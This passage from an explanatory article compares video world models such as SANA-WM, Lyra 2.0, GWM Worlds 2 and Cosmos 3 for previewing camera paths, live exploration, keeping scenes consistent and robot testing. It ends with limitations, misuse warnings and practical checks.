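Previewing paths with the streaming model and making only the final videos with the bidirectional one saves more time. Twenty previews take about 14 minutes on an H200, and two final clips take another 33 minutes on an H100. Making all 20 with the bidirectional model would take 5.4 hours. But the bidirectional model generates a new video, so the scenery it invents around each corner will differ from the preview's. The streaming model's weak camera accuracy also makes its previews a poor guide to framing. They are more useful for spotting routes that run into walls or scenes that become incoherent.

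### Live exploration

For live use, a model has to generate frames as fast as they play, respond quickly and keep going until the user stops. The streaming model is fast enough on an H200 without the refiner, but it takes a second or more to react to a key press. It suits a landscape better than a house, where the user will keep returning to rooms that the model retains little information about.

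Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system that generates 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound and no preset length. Runway built it much as NVIDIA built the streaming model, by converting a bidirectional model into a fast causal one.

The main difference is in the controls. A GWM Worlds 2 session starts with a description of what should persist, including the setting, the characters, and rules such as how gravity works or whom the camera follows. The user then adds a stream of events, each a short text with start and end times, addressed to one character or the whole scene. A separate stream moves the camera. In one of Runway's examples, a street sweeper gives a woman directions, then goes back to sweeping leaves.

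GWM Worlds 2 is designed to handle timed events, such as a door opening 12 seconds into the video, which SANA-WM can't do reliably from its single prompt. However, Runway labels GWM Worlds 2 a research preview, so it is a risky basis for a product with a launch date.

World Labs also has a live version of Atlas. *Frameboy* (2026) introduces a demo that streams up to 15 frames a second from cloud GPUs to a browser. The user explores a scene for which Atlas already has a set of views, either from a curated list or built in Viewfinder. Those views should help a room look the same on the second visit, because the model can refer to them both times. World Labs says Frameboy needs a powerful server and is "not cheap" compared with ordinary rendering on the user's own machine. Foroudian mentions reports of $0.50 a minute ($30 an hour), but could not confirm them from official documents.

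The hosted systems are probably easier for anyone who only wants to explore. SANA-WM's advantage is that a developer can run it privately and modify it, as the HLA-WM team did with the model's memory.

### A place that has to stay the same

When SANA-WM's camera leaves a room and returns, nothing forces the bookcase to be where it was. Lyra 2.0, from another NVIDIA lab, adds an explicit record of where things are. Shen, Bahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Lyra 2.0*, describe a loop that works as follows:

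1. The model generates a piece of video along the user's camera path.
2. The system estimates the 3D geometry of each frame and adds it to a cloud of points, which the user can inspect while planning the next move.
3. Before generating the next piece, it uses the geometry to find the earlier frames that show most of what the camera is about to see.
4. It matches positions in those frames to positions in the new views and passes the matches to the transformer through attention, along with a compressed history of the video.
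5. A reconstruction network converts the finished frames into a Gaussian splat scene or a mesh, a surface made of small polygons.

The geometry only determines where the model looks, and the transformer still generates the image. A small error in the estimated depth should therefore produce a slightly wrong reference instead of a visible hole in a wall. Shen and colleagues also trained the model on its own flawed output so that it learned to correct drift instead of continuing it.

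A system with estimated geometry can in principle detect a wall between two nearby cameras, unlike HLA-WM, which also selects old material by camera view. Moving things are presumably harder for it, because the points from a person who has walked away remain in the geometry.

Exporting the scene as a mesh more completely solves the problem of returning to a place, because a game engine then draws the same bookcase every time, however long the user stays away. Shen and colleagues exported scenes to Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and had a delivery robot drive through one.

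SANA-WM has no such export, although other software can reconstruct a scene from its video. Zhu and colleagues used Pi3X to do this for three benchmark videos and recovered coherent structures and camera paths, but three selected examples don't show how often it works. If a bookcase has moved a metre when the camera returns, the reconstruction has to combine two incompatible versions of the room. Lyra's team fine-tuned its reconstruction network on generated video, which should help the network handle small inconsistencies.

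Lyra 2.0 is also easier to adapt than SANA-WM, whose training code may not all be public. The weights and inference code for Lyra 2.0 came out on 15 April 2026, a four-step version followed two days later, and the planning interface and training code came out on 15 July. A company should still check the licence on the weights.

Atlas is worth trying first for a real place. According to ifanr, Viewfinder can reconstruct one from up to 64 pictures, and a separate tool converts the resulting splats to a mesh for game engines. Each extra picture leaves less of the scene for the model to generate. Lyra 2.0 is the natural choice for a user who has only one picture of an imaginary place.

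### Testing a robot or a car

Testing a robot's decisions requires a simulator that responds to actions, which rules out SANA-WM. It can still produce varied footage for narrower tests, such as checking whether a vision system recognizes doors from unusual angles.

NVIDIA (2026) released the four Cosmos 3 simulation models, each with 16 billion parameters, on 5 November. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts two of them. Sim-Bimanual takes 59 joint values from a two-armed robot and predicts the next video frames directly. With Sim-Transfer, a conventional simulator handles the physics by calculating contacts and distances, and the model only turns the result into realistic camera images.

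Suppose a gripper closes one centimetre to the left of a cup. A physics simulator calculates that the fingers miss the cup, which stays on the table, and Sim-Transfer should draw it there. Sim-Bimanual has to predict the miss from patterns in its training data. If it draws the cup in the gripper, the policy gets credit for a failed grasp and chooses its next action based on an incorrect image. O'Shei considers the physics simulator far more reliable for validating policies, because small errors in predicted video compound from frame to frame. That seems right where a good simulator exists. Folding a towel or pouring rice is harder for conventional simulators, so a learned model is more useful there.

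The weights are open under the OpenMDW licence, and O'Shei notes that developers can train the models further on data from their own cameras and sensors. The wider Cosmos 3 family also comes with training scripts and datasets. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes the family as intended for robots, self-driving vehicles and monitored spaces such as factories.

Another option for a robot that only has to navigate is to export a Lyra scene to Isaac Sim, where a physics engine stops the robot from passing through walls.

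### Limits, warnings and checks

Zhu and colleagues list SANA-WM's small scale and lack of explicit 3D memory among its limitations. They also say it can drift in scenes with a lot of movement, from rare viewpoints and in longer videos. SANA-WM was only average at following the path in the WorldCrafter test, which included moving subjects and longer videos. A 30-second video of a still street at eye level is a much safer request than a two-minute bird's-eye view of a crowded market.

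Another limit is that the public videos in the training data cover some places and cultures far better than others, so Zhu and colleagues warn against assuming that the model works equally well everywhere. A team that needs footage of hospital wards or rural clinics should test the model on such scenes, because the benchmark's averages may not apply there.

The SANA-WM paper warns that people may mistake generated video for real footage, and that developers may trust generated simulations too much when planning for robots or cars.

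The first risk is greatest when the starting picture is a real photograph. An estate agent could turn one photo of a living room into a tour that continues down a hallway. The model would have invented the hallway, but nothing in the video would show where the photo ends. Zhu and colleagues advise users to keep any watermarks, record how they made a video and never present it as evidence of real events. A useful record includes the starting picture and its source, the prompt, the camera path, the model version and whether the refiner ran. A tour like the agent's also needs a visible label, because viewers won't see the record.

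For planning, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking decisions against real data and adding task-specific safety tests. Suppose policy A completes 80 of 100 generated tasks and policy B completes 70. Before choosing A, the team should run both on a smaller set of the same tasks with the real robot. If B does clearly better there, A is scoring well in the simulator for behavior that doesn't work in reality, and generating more videos won't fix the problem.

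Some checks are worthwhile for any use of SANA-WM:

- **Generate several videos with different random noise.** A single video doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.
- **Measure the camera path with a tool other than Pi3X.** An unrelated tool is more likely to reveal any errors that SANA-WM picked up from Pi3X in training.
- **Send the camera away and back.** The gap should be as long as the longest one in the planned video, because a room that survives five seconds out of view may not survive 40.
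- **Test the exact version that will do the job.** Changing either the generator or the refiner can change how well the video follows the path.
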